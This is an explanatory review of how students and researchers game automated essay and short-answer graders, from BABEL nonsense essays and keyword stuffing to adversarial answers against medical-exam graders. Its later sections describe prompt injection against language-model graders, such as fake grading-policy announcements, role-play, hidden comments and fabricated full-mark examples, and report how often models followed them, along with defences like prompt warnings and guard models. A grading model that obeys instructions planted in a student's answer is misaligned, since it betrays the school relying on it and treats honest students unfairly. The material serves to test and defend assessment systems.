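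In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program called BABEL (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator). It takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of about 500 words with mostly orderly syntax, many long and rare words, and no meaning. "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" is a typical sentence. The team met once a week for four weeks. The essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access. Pearson, a large education company, had earlier refused Perelman access to its engine.

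To test e-rater, Perelman paid to submit practice GRE essays to a website where the engine alone scored them. He lists the results on his page, *BABEL Generator*. Of 38 equally meaningless essays, 16 received the top score of 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4. Perelman had lengthened many of them by shuffling together the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. Length evidently mattered, since none of the ten essays under 890 words got a 6, while 14 of the 21 with at least 950 words did. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got a zero and a notice that it was too long to score.

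Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a far larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks. The scores didn't change on a task that asks learners of English to compare two sources.

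The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own feature values to tell BABEL essays from honest ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that were not used in training. BABEL essays use such rare words that their vocabulary values didn't overlap with those of honest essays. These values had also led e-rater to overmark them, because its formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results without checking whether any honest essay has had similar values.

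Cahill and colleagues also ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real tests to see whether it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90 according to their table, though their abstract gives 76. Human markers had given 89 of the 90 either the lowest score or no score, so the classifier rarely flagged competent writers.

Perelman replied that the detector "offers a solution in search of a problem", because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can learn to pad their essays and memorise long, rare words, and he expects the detector to miss essays of that kind. In his view, ETS had mainly solved a public relations problem.

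The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a student is unlikely to produce anything like a BABEL essay, and that nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to detect. Their detector's perfect result is for the output of one program, and neither side tested how many padded essays by coached students it would catch. Perelman's evidence shows that e-rater alone badly overmarked nonsense, but not how much real candidates gain in an exam where a person also reads the essay.

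Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and measured an essay's cohesion as the average similarity between all pairs of its content words. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive honest ones. On the fifth, which asked students to compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. This measure might catch a student who scatters memorised rare words at random, but it would probably miss padding that stays on topic, because repeating a point keeps the words closely related.

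### Does gaming an engine take a good writer?

Palermo argues that a student able to game an engine must already write well. This resembles an older claim that expert writers can fool an engine but students can't. Perelman says he built BABEL to test the older claim by having something less intelligent than any student try to fool the engines.

BABEL refutes one version of the claim, since a program with no ability to write produced text that scored a 6. It does not refute the version about students in an exam, because they would have to produce the text themselves, from memory and within a time limit. Bejar's result gives that version some support, as a memorised list of synonyms seems to help little when only a few are used.

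Researchers at ETS found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did, on average. In a passage that Perelman quotes, they suggest that coaching schools may be part of the explanation, because they have students memorise large chunks of text. A human marker may recognise such text as somewhat off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. The gap could have other causes, but if the researchers are right, these candidates got credit for writing they couldn't have produced on their own.

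The claim is false for short answers. In 2020, a boy who had just started junior high school in the United States submitted his first history homework on Edgenuity, a platform for online classes, and within seconds got 50 out of 100. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, worked out by trial and error that the software graded answers by their keywords. Her son then began writing two full sentences followed by every keyword that might apply. *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, in The Independent, reports that he got 100% on every assignment after that, which Simmons wrote he had done "without learning a thing".

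Edgenuity's website explained that on some questions an answer with none of the keywords earns 0% and an answer with at least one earns 100%. On others, the percentage depends on how many keywords the answer contains, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. Some students found that they could get a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box, according to an article from The Verge excerpted in Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. That works whenever the question contains a keyword.

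More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform at the time, though short answers made up only a small part of the work. Nobody seems to have counted how many students used the trick, and the press accounts draw on only a handful of people. One student used it when "completely clueless" and said it usually worked. Another left the keywords out of some answers to avoid attention. Teachers could review the software's grades, but students doubted that they did. Conditions favored gaming because scores came back at once, a wrong guess seems to have carried little penalty, and Simmons had tweeted the method, so nobody else had to search for it.

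A scoring engine that uses text features as stand-ins for quality is protected from exploitation only to the extent that those features are hard to produce without writing ability. A weak writer would struggle to produce a thousand words of varied sentences in half an hour, but could easily list nouns from the textbook.

### Neural graders inherit the problem

A fine-tuned neural network can also be exploited, even though it has no hand-picked features. It learns from the same honest answers, and it can use anything that correlates with a high score in them as a stand-in for quality, including patterns that no designer would have chosen.

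Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, compared a neural network with an older kind of grader that looks for short sequences of letters and words. They trained both on ten short-answer questions from a public contest. They then generated 25,000 worthless answers, which consisted of random letters, random words, strings of nouns on the topic, or correct answers with the words shuffled.

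A sound grader would give all of these answers a zero. The older grader did so for about 77% of them, and the neural network for only 53%. The neural network was easier to fool even though it was more accurate on honest answers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67. This comparison slightly disadvantages graders that rarely give a zero, because it counts any partial credit as a failure. Even so, each grader gave credit to more than 90% of the random-letter answers on its worst question.

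The string in the title of Ding and colleagues' paper got full marks from the older grader on a chemistry question. They traced this to pairs of letters such as "ns" and "kg", which the grader had learned to reward because they are common in correct answers, as in "constant" and the abbreviation for kilogram. No student would guess these pairs, but any student can supply words related to the question, which also made worthless answers more likely to succeed.

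The researchers tried several repairs on the older grader. When they removed letter sequences and single words from its features, it rejected nearly all worthless answers of most kinds. But it also got worse at recognising correct answers with bad spelling, which the letter sequences were meant to help with. Adding 1,000 shuffled answers to the training data, marked as wrong, gave the best balance. This is adversarial training, in which developers train a grader on examples of the tricks they want it to resist. The researchers also tried a filter that sent answers made up mostly of non-words to a teacher. It worked well against random letters but also flagged about 3.6% of honest answers.

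Essay graders have the same weakness on a larger scale. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested one feature engine and four neural graders on altered versions of American school essays. They changed up to a quarter of each essay, for example by inserting song lyrics, unrelated lines from Wikipedia or plainly false statements. On a ten-point scale, scores fell by no more than two points on average, and some changes raised them by about one. Unrelated additions raised scores on average. One neural grader had already been adversarially trained on scrambled and off-topic essays, but it wasn't robust to these changes either.

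Human markers took off three or four points for the same changes. However, they knew the original essay's score when they marked the altered one, which probably made them look for ways the changes had made it worse. Markers who saw only the altered essay might have been more lenient, but hardly any would have given it a higher mark for the song lyrics.

### Short answers in a medical exam

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on ACTA, a system that marks short answers in medical exams with near-human accuracy. Most of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops exams for American medical students. They review similar earlier attacks, including one in which Filighera and colleagues inserted carefully chosen adjectives and adverbs into answers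 to make graders misjudge them.

A typical question describes a patient, such as a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis, in this case Guillain-Barré syndrome. ACTA finds the human-marked answer closest in meaning to the student's and copies its mark if the two are similar enough. The study used 36,735 real answers to 71 questions. On honest answers, ACTA reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means accepting every correct answer and no wrong ones.

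They simulated three things that a student who doesn't know the diagnosis might do:

- copy words from the description of the patient
- summarise the description (ChatGPT wrote the summaries)
- list the right diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules count as incorrect

Every one of these answers should have failed. The table shows the percentage that each grader accepted as correct.

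| Grader | Copied words | Summary | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA, no adversarial training | 6.1 | 18.9 | 43.5 |
| ACTA, trained on all three strategies | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| ACTA, trained only on the other two | 6.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Five models combined, trained on all three | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Five models combined, trained only on the other two | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, no adversarial training | 11 | 3 | 1 |

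Without adversarial training, ACTA accepted more than 40% of the mixed lists. An earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues found that the same trick worked 57% of the time against a grader of this type. These figures overstate a student's chance of success because every simulated list contained the right diagnosis. A student whose list has a 50% chance of including it would succeed about 22% of the time, which is still worthwhile for someone who would otherwise leave the answer blank.

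Adversarial training helped a great deal against the tricks it included. The acceptance rate for mixed lists fell from 43.5% to 4.1%, while the F1 score on honest answers stayed at about 0.98. To test unfamiliar tricks, the researchers trained the grader on two of the strategies and tested it on the third, which is closer to the situation of a developer who can't know what students will try next. ACTA became much better at rejecting summaries and mixed lists that it had never trained on, but it accepted copied words slightly more often than before.

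Combining ACTA with four other models that had already been trained on medical or scientific text gave a modest further gain. The combined rows of the table show results for ridge regression, which learns how much weight to give each model's output. It did at least as well as a simple majority vote in every test. But on mixed lists that were not in the training data, the five models together did no better than ACTA alone, probably because they had all trained on the same examples and so made many of the same errors.

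GPT-4, which is now an old model, had a different pattern of errors. It received only the question and the student's answer, and it was the best grader at rejecting mixed lists and the worst at rejecting copied words. The researchers tested it on just 100 answers per strategy, so its 1% is a single answer and could easily be luck. The 11% for copied words is more solid. When a copied phrase was too general to point to any disease, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then gave the student credit for it. (None of the simulated answers contained instructions addressed to the model, which is another way to manipulate graders of this kind.)

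Because ACTA and GPT-4 make mistakes on different answers, requiring both to accept an answer would stop many of the tricks in the table, though Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues didn't try this. It would also reject more correct answers, because GPT-4 judged only 93% of real answers correctly and sometimes rejected an answer over a small spelling mistake.

Software generated all the gamed answers in the study, and real students may be more inventive. The researchers also caution that a grader trained to detect gamed answers could penalise unusual but legitimate ones, especially from students who aren't native speakers of English. These errors could easily go unnoticed when the overall F1 score is 0.98.

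## Manipulating graders built on large language models

A student can manipulate a grader built on a large language model by writing instructions into an answer, which the model may then follow. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't work on feature engines or fine-tuned classifiers. For the anaemia question, the model receives its instructions, the marked examples and the student's answer as one continuous text. Developers usually put labels or quotation marks around the answer, but these are also just text, so they don't guarantee that the model will treat everything inside them as part of the answer. If a student adds a sentence that seems to come from the examiner, the model may follow it as it follows the developer's instructions.

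Training a model to follow instructions makes it useful as a grader but also seems to make it easier to manipulate. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic version of the model Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to continue text, and a version also trained to follow instructions. The researchers added a role-play instruction to grading prompts from five sets of questions. The basic version gave the verdict the attacker wanted in at most 8% of cases on any set, and the instruction-following version did so in 53 to 81%. The gap may be partly because the basic version is bad at answering in the required form.

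Students can inject text into their answers to claim that the rubric or the correct answer has changed, swap the question for an easier one, demand full marks, or assign the grader a role, such as a very lenient teacher. They can hide this text, for example in a web-page comment that a person reading the formatted answer wouldn't see. They can also inject invented marked answers, all with full marks, which contain no instructions but resemble the genuine examples that many grading prompts include.

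*SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of manipulation on 428 real exam answers on machine learning and computer networking, which Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored from 1 to 10. A false announcement of a new grading policy raised scores by an average of 2.15 points, a hidden comment by 1.31, an open demand by 1.15 and a role-play by 0.34. The average gain across all four was 1.23 points.

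### One text for every question

The most thorough test of what an ordinary student could achieve is in *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026). The imagined student submits each answer once and sees only the final score. The student doesn't know the grading model, its prompt or the rubric, and doesn't see the questions in advance. The injected text therefore has to work on any question, and the student adds it to an answer without changing the answer itself.

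The researchers used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The grading scales ran from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Five models served as graders: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the rubric, in that order.

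The injected text took three forms. The first was a set of five short texts written by hand without feedback from a grader, as a student might write them. The second was a text written by a second language model, which tried it on 20 answers to practice questions and revised it based on the scores, keeping the best version after each round. The third was a set of 32 fabricated grading examples in which every answer received full marks, whatever its quality.

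On average, 56.9% of attempts raised the score. The fabricated examples worked best overall but are the hardest to use, because a student would have to paste 32 of them into the answer box. That is easy in homework but much harder in a supervised exam.

The graders differed greatly in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude raised its score in fewer than 10% of attempts with the handwritten and automatically refined texts on all four question sets, but it was vulnerable to the fabricated examples. The three commercial models generally resisted better than the two open ones, probably because their developers train them to ignore well-known kinds of injection. That training may not cover fabricated examples, because they don't resemble an order to disregard the rubric.

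Automated refinement worked less well and less consistently than the handwritten texts, which is surprising for a method that uses feedback. The method comes from research on getting chatbots to produce forbidden content, where the attacking model can read the target's replies and work out why an attempt failed. Here it saw only numerical scores, and it couldn't tell from a 1 out of 3 whether the grader had ignored the injected text, misunderstood it or recognised it as a trick.

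The researchers refined the text against Gemini alone, so it may also have lost some of its effect on the other models. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because in a later test with defensive instructions in the prompt, the refined text raised 41% of GPT-5-mini's scores but only 18% of Gemini's. The result is mildly reassuring about searches where a student improves an answer by watching its score, at least on scales as coarse as these, but the handwritten texts did better without any search.

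### How much of the success is luck

Li and colleagues counted any rise in the score as a success. Language models often give the same answer different scores when they grade it twice, so some of these rises would have happened without an attack. If a second grading changes the score 20% of the time, and half of those changes are upward, an injected text with no effect would count as a success in 10% of attempts.

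This kind of variation is common. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5-72B grade each school science answer ten times. All ten gradings agreed on about 86% of the answers when there were two possible verdicts, but on only 54% when there were five.

Li and colleagues graded every answer five times and averaged the success rates, but each rate includes some successes due to chance, and averaging doesn't remove them. The proper comparison would be with a second grading of the unaltered answer, which their measure doesn't include. Claude's success rate of under 10% for the handwritten and refined texts could therefore be due to chance alone.

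*SteadyEval* illustrates how misleading a success rate can be. When the researchers cleaned the answers before grading, the average effect of an attack fell to −0.05 points out of ten. Yet 27 to 36% of attempts, depending on the kind of attack, still raised the score by at least two points, and large falls cancelled out these rises. The researchers had set the model to always choose its most likely output, so small differences in the text probably caused most of this variation, rather than randomness in the grading.

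The average change in score is a better measure, because random rises and falls cancel out. It is the same as the score lift that Higgins and Heilman used for older engines. The main finding of Li and colleagues still holds by this measure. Even with defensive instructions in the prompt, the fabricated examples raised average scores by 12% of the scale for GPT-5-mini and Claude, 21% for Gemini, 30% for Llama and 40% for Qwen. Luck can't explain gains of that size in one direction. With the same instructions in place, the handwritten texts lowered the average score Claude gave by 3% of the scale.

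### Defensive instructions and guard models

The easiest defence is to warn the grader in its own prompt. Li and colleagues tried three warnings, separately and together. The first comes before the student's answer, marks where the answer begins and ends, and labels everything inside as untrusted. The second comes after the answer and lists common tricks for the grader to disregard. The third comes at the end of the prompt and repeats that only the original rubric and score range count.

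These warnings reduced the effect of the handwritten texts and the fabricated examples, and they changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. But more than 30% of attempts still succeeded against most of the graders other than Claude.

The position of the warning may matter. The researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B, which is the weight the model gives to each part of a text as it writes its output. The warning before the answer reduced attention to the injected text by 54.5%, while the other two warnings reduced it by roughly 28% and 32%. A likely reason is that these models process text in order, so an earlier warning can affect how the model interprets the answer, while a later one comes after the model has already interpreted it. These results come from one small model, and attention is only a rough guide to what determines a score.

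A stronger defence is a guard model, a second model that screens answers for manipulation before grading. Some guards also check the grader's written reasoning afterwards. Checking the reasoning can work because it sometimes contains evidence of the manipulation. Li and colleagues found explanations that gave the grader's updated instructions as the reason for the higher score.

Of the two best guards, PIGuard, a model built to detect prompt injection, caught 94% of the handwritten texts, and OSS-Guard, which works from a written policy, caught 96%. PIGuard also caught 88% of the refined texts and 78% of the fabricated examples, while OSS-Guard caught only 6.5% and 3%. A developer who tested both guards only on familiar tricks would have had no reason to prefer PIGuard. PIGuard's 78% is an average across sets of questions, and its detection rate varied widely between them. With GPT-5-mini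 as the grader, it caught 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry but 51% in earth science.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that still raised the score under each defence.

| Grader | Handwritten text, warnings | Handwritten text, PIGuard | Fabricated examples, warnings | Fabricated examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 6 | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56 | 22 | 56 | 23 |
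| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 4 | 84 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 7 | 73 | 18 |

PIGuard also wrongly flagged few honest answers, roughly three or four in a thousand, as estimated from its reported accuracy. These errors still matter when few students cheat. If 10 answers in 1,000 contain a handwritten attack, PIGuard would catch about nine of them but also flag three or four honest answers, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

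### Restoring a flagged answer's score

The guard columns in the table depend on a generous assumption. Whenever PIGuard flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave it the score it had received before they added the injected text. A school doesn't have that score because it sees only the suspicious answer, so it must either remove the suspicious part and grade the rest, or ask a human marker.

*SteadyEval* tests removing the injected text before grading. Anghel and colleagues trained a copy of Mistral-7B to rewrite each answer without that text, then passed the result to the ordinary grader. On average, the inflation disappeared. But they trained and tested the filter on answers from the same two exams, with the same four kinds of injection, so the result doesn't show that it would work on other kinds of injection or in other courses.

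Cleaning also changed honest students' scores, because every answer went through the filter. The grader's average distance from the human score fell from 2.81 to 2.25 points on honest machine-learning answers but rose from 2.59 to 3.27 on honest networking answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether networking scores went up or down, since it reports that cleaning raised honest scores in both subjects but also that it led to undermarking in networking. Networking answers are often short and earn marks for exact terms, such as the name of a protocol. If the filter shortens or rephrases such an answer, it can remove those terms.

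A school could limit this harm by cleaning only the answers that look suspicious, as Anghel and colleagues suggest. Sending those answers to a human marker instead would avoid the need for cleaning, but would take more of the marker's time.

The same experiment shows why accuracy is a poor measure of manipulation. Without the filter, attacked answers received scores closer to the human ones than honest answers did, with an average error of 2.14 points instead of 2.67. A developer who tracked only the average error would have concluded that the attacks had improved the grader. The error fell because the human marks were fairly high, so inflated scores were closer to them.

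### Flipping a verdict from wrong to right

*GradingAttack* measures how often an attack makes a grader that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" give the verdict the attacker wants. It combines this success rate with a measure of camouflage, which is higher for attacks that leave the grader's overall accuracy unchanged, since a teacher who monitors accuracy would be less likely to notice them. Li, Filippov and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to criticise the study for measuring an attack only by how much it reduces grading accuracy, even though students want higher scores.

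With the settings in the paper, the combined score works out as

$$\text{CAS}=\sqrt{S}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$$

Here S is the success rate and r is the accuracy after the attack divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. An attack that leaves accuracy intact scores about five times as high as an equally successful attack that halves it. But the formula is symmetric around r = 0.5, so an equally successful attack that destroyed 99% of the grader's accuracy would score as high as one that left it intact, which can't be intended. The plain success rates are easier to interpret.

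The researchers tested seven open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their role-play instruction succeeded in 38 to 49% of cases on average, depending on the set of questions. For comparison, they used a program to search for a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) that pushed the model towards the desired verdict. These strings succeeded in only 15 to 28% of cases, and finding them requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a student wouldn't have.

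These figures probably overstate the danger from students in one respect. The researchers usually placed the injected text after the entire grading prompt, while a student can normally write only inside the answer. On a set of Chinese university entrance questions, injected text succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the prompt and 15 to 30% of the time beside the student's answer, depending on its position. For four of the five question sets, 42 language models wrote the "student" answers, because the original datasets contained only questions and solutions.

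The fifth set consists of real science answers. Deng and colleagues used the same collection but replaced each answer entirely with a fixed string, which in some tests was an instruction to mark the answer correct or an imitation of a grading form. Their grader rejected over 90% of these strings as irrelevant, contradictory or off the subject. In *GradingAttack*, by contrast, Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, gave the verdict the attacker wanted on more than 99% of the science answers.

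Several differences could explain this, including model size and the wording and position of the text. Perhaps the most important is that *GradingAttack* left a real answer in place. A grader can easily detect that a question is unanswered when the submission contains only an instruction, but a plausible attempt followed by an instruction gives it something to award marks for. A student who has written half an answer may therefore gain more from prompt injection than one who has written nothing.

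### A national exam in Estonia

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models could help mark the essays. The essays studied came from a 2024 national trial exam. The rubric has nine criteria, from argument to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a total of 27. The model scored each criterion in a separate request.

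In a small test of prompt injection, the researchers added one line to the end of each of 100 essays by ninth-grade students. The line claimed to override the grading instructions. The prompt to the grader, GPT-4.1, contained no warning about such text. Every essay's score rose, by between 2 and 16 points, with an average gain of 6.43.

GPT-4.1 gave honest essays in this year group about 17.8 points on average, which left roughly 9.2 to gain, and the added line raised scores by about 70% of that. The increase was also more than twice the grader's usual distance from the human score, 2.94 points. Every essay gained, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Karjus and colleagues call this an illustration rather than a systematic analysis. They tested one wording on one model, which OpenAI had released in 2025, and newer models with a warning in the prompt might do much better.

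The researchers conclude that machines should score exams only alongside people. At present, two experts independently mark each essay in Estonia's upper secondary exam, and the grade is the average of their scores. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third expert marks the essay, which happened to 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. The researchers outline two ways to add a machine. In the first, it would replace one of the two experts, and a human moderator would resolve large disagreements. In the second, it would score every essay first, and people would concentrate on borderline essays, disagreements and anomalies such as prompt injection.

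Karjus and colleagues expect people in either role would probably catch injected text, but didn't test this. The disagreement rule alone might not be enough. If the 30% refers to the whole scale, the limit is 8.1 points out of 27. An average gain of 6.43 points would stay below it unless the machine and the expert already disagreed, and the student would keep about 3.2 points after averaging. Protection would then depend on the expert noticing and reporting the added line, which is likely if the line is visible in an essay the expert reads in full, but much less likely if the student has hidden it.

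### Exploiting a model without giving it instructions

Students can also exploit a language model's biases as a grader, much as they exploited older scoring engines' reliance on word counts. An answer written this way contains no commands, so a guard model that looks for prompt injection won't detect it.

The most extreme version is an answer with no content. Deng and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others in which a "null model", a program that returns the same output whatever the question, won surprisingly often in contests where language models compared pairs of chatbot responses. To test whether this also works on student answers, Deng and colleagues replaced answers with a bare opening word, an admission of ignorance or a claim that the answer was very good. Their grader rejected more than 90% of these too.

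The weakness only partly carries over, probably because a grader with a rubric and a reference answer has something definite to look for. A judge in a chatbot contest often has to decide which of two responses seems better without a reference answer.

In some of the remaining failures, the grader received only an opening word, worked out a correct justification from the reference answer, and credited the student with it. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in the medical exam study, when it worked out the diagnosis itself and gave the student the mark. In other failures, the grader treated a claim about the answer's quality as the student's own commentary and gave partial credit.

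Partial credit seems to be the weak point more generally. When Deng and colleagues asked the grader for five labels instead of two, its agreement with the human verdict fell from 76% to 57%, and it often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct". A student who can't answer a question may therefore score higher by writing something on the topic than by leaving it blank. Human markers sometimes reward this too.

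A subtler trick is to restate the rubric. The undated developer blog MPT Solutions describes a test with 12 invented answers that contained no correct content. Some gave instructions, while others appealed to authority or sympathy, or described what a correct answer would explain without explaining it. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 12, even without a warning in its prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs about a tenth as much, accepted one, which restated the rubric. Haiku rejected all 12 when the warning was added.

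With only 12 cases, a grader that accepted one such answer in five would still reject all of them about 7% of the time. The test also left out fabricated examples, which worked best in the experiments above. But the blog usefully warns that a school that switches to a cheaper model may lose protection without noticing unless it repeats the tests.

Some evidence also suggests that language models reward the appearance of understanding. The University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025) describes a study in which the model Mixtral relied on shortcuts when it graded students' written science explanations. Karjus and colleagues cite evaluations in which models assessing writing in academic subjects tended to reward fluent prose over deeper reasoning.

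In a further experiment, Karjus and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the public rubric, rewritten as advice, and had it write 20 exam essays. GPT-4.1 then graded them, giving 19 the full 27 points and the remaining one 26. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2. In the real marking of 764 students' essays, one group of human markers gave full marks seven times and the other twice.

The result suggests that writing deliberately to each line of the rubric is very effective with such a grader, although an essay written by an AI isn't gaming in the sense used here. No human marked the generated essays, and they may have been excellent, so the result doesn't show that the grader was wrong. The experiments also didn't isolate length or a confident tone, so they don't show how much a student would gain by making the same wrong answer longer or more confident.

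### Scoring each criterion separately

A developer can limit the damage by never letting the model decide the total. MPT Solutions recommends asking the model a yes-or-no question about each criterion and having ordinary code add up the marks. If criterion i is worth $w_i$ marks and the model's verdict $b_i$ is 1 or 0, the total is

$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,b_i$$

A successful injection can change the verdicts but not the weights, so it can't raise a score above the maximum. An attack that affects one criterion gains only the marks for that criterion. Teachers can also see from the stored verdicts which criteria the grader marked as met, so a thin answer with a suspiciously complete set is easier to spot than one with only a high overall score.

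Judging each point separately limits the gain from injected text less than it may seem to. Suppose an answer to the anaemia question earns four of the ten points, and the injected text has a 50% chance of working each time the model reads it. If the model gives one overall score, the student has a 50% chance of gaining all six missing points, for an average gain of three. If the model judges the points separately and the outcomes are independent, the student has a 50% chance of gaining each missing point, so the average gain is still three. The chance of full marks falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 64, but the result is just as unfair on average.

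Scoring each criterion separately isn't enough to prevent manipulation. GPT-4.1 judged the Estonian essays on each of the nine criteria in a separate request, but the essays still gained 6.43 points because all nine requests contained the same injected line.

Separate scoring helps more when different kinds of software judge different criteria. Karjus and colleagues also built a feature-based grader for the five criteria that concern language and formatting, which account for 15 of the 27 points. It did about as well as the language models or better, especially on punctuation and spelling, although it had a slight advantage because it could give fractional scores. Because this grader measures features such as missing commas, it can't follow instructions inserted in an essay. If it scored those five criteria, prompt injection could affect only the other 12 points. Students could still game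 the features, for example by stuffing an essay with synonyms, but they would need a different trick for the language model that judges content, and the synonyms might lower the content score.

### Evidence from classrooms

Researchers or developers, not students, wrote the injected texts in all of these experiments. The results show what such text can do to a grader, but not how often students use it. In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) also use a constructed scenario, but one closer to everyday teaching, in which a teacher assesses an exam with popular language models. They warn that injected text can easily get past the teacher as well.

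Students have some reason to try injecting text into their answers, since it takes almost no effort, one version works on many questions, and a class can share it in a message. But unlike padding an essay with long words, it usually leaves plain evidence of intent in the answer, so the risk of punishment depends mostly on whether anybody reads the answers.

Only one of these sources, MPT Solutions, describes a grader in real use, at Dartmouth College. It reports that no student manipulated the grader into giving credit, but the quizzes were optional and ungraded, so a student who fooled it would have gained nothing.

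## How memorised templates spread in the Pearson Test of English

Candidates have gamed the Pearson Test of English for years, usually by memorising a template with gaps for the topic. Pearson, which owns the test, has published a good deal about its attempts to stop them. PTE Academic, the version for university places and visas, dates from 2009. Candidates take it on a computer in a test centre, and until recently software scored nearly every answer without human help.

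### What a high score is worth

According to Pearson, more than 3,500 universities and colleges accept the test. The Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British governments also accept it for visa applications. In *Test Taker Perspectives* (Barrow, 2025), a Pearson survey of 663 people who had tried a revised version, the most common reasons for wanting to take the test were study (36%) and permanent residency (34%).

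According to *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*, a 2017 report by the Australian broadcaster SBS, "Proficient" English earned 10 points towards a skilled visa and "Superior" English earned 20. Superior English required at least 79 out of 90 in each of four skills, so a candidate who scored 78 in speaking got ten fewer visa points.

Louise Kennedy, the vet in the report, had two degrees and had worked in Australia for two years. She fell short of 79 in speaking, although English is her first language. Pearson stood by its process but offered her another test, according to The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017). SBS's *Outsmarting the computer* recounts that other applicants told The Guardian they had met the standard by learning to outsmart the computer. When a native speaker fails, other candidates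 have some reason to think that passing depends on knowing what the software rewards, although one failed test doesn't show that the software scored badly in general.

### One text for almost any question

In the essay task, candidates write 200 to 300 words on a given topic. Memorising whole essays is impractical because Pearson draws on a large pool of questions. If there were 100 questions, a candidate would have to learn about 25,000 words, whereas a single template of about 250 words fits most of the questions.

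*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reprints a template from the web with about 225 fixed words and four gaps. A candidate who writes a few words in each gap gets an essay of acceptable length, more than nine-tenths of it written by someone else. The fixed text claims that the topic brings benefits in many fields, which is vague enough to suit nearly any question about whether something is a good idea. Templates also supply advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences, much like the padding that raised scores on older essay-scoring engines.

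Templates for speaking tasks are cruder. In one task, candidates look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds, then have 40 seconds to describe it. In another, they hear up to 90 seconds of a lecture and have 40 seconds to retell it. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Pearson researchers Hughes and Clesham (2024) describe picture templates with a fixed opening and ending and short sentences in between that each name a colour or a number. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers in advance, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham say these responses don't score especially well. A template may still help a weak speaker, because reciting a rehearsed text is easier than improvising, and the software scores fluency and pronunciation separately from content.

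From the start, the software gave a zero to answers that were too short, unintelligible, completely off topic or not in English. This stopped basic templates, but later ones were harder to recognise. They insert the topic in several places, so the essay can look relevant to both the software and a human marker who reads only that essay. Neither Pearson paper reports how many points a template adds.

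### Coaching, videos and repeat attempts

Samant and colleagues note that a web search for PTE templates turns up forums, influencers and coaching companies promoting them as a sure route to a high score. Candidates therefore don't have to work out a trick themselves.

Some candidates get templates from a teacher. Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation*, interviewed ten Chinese candidates who had taken the shorter version of the test that Pearson introduced in November 2021. Half had attended preparation classes, which typically provided questions from past tests, tactics for each task and template answers. One candidate said it was possible to "score really high in speaking" without being a very strong speaker. Ten people can't represent all candidates, and only five shared their score reports.

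In Barrow's interviews, one candidate described social media groups whose members post the questions they remember from the exam. Others used YouTube tutors, including one in Punjabi, or paid 30 Australian dollars for a month of daily exercises on an app. Most of this is ordinary preparation, but templates can spread through the same channels as easily as practice questions.

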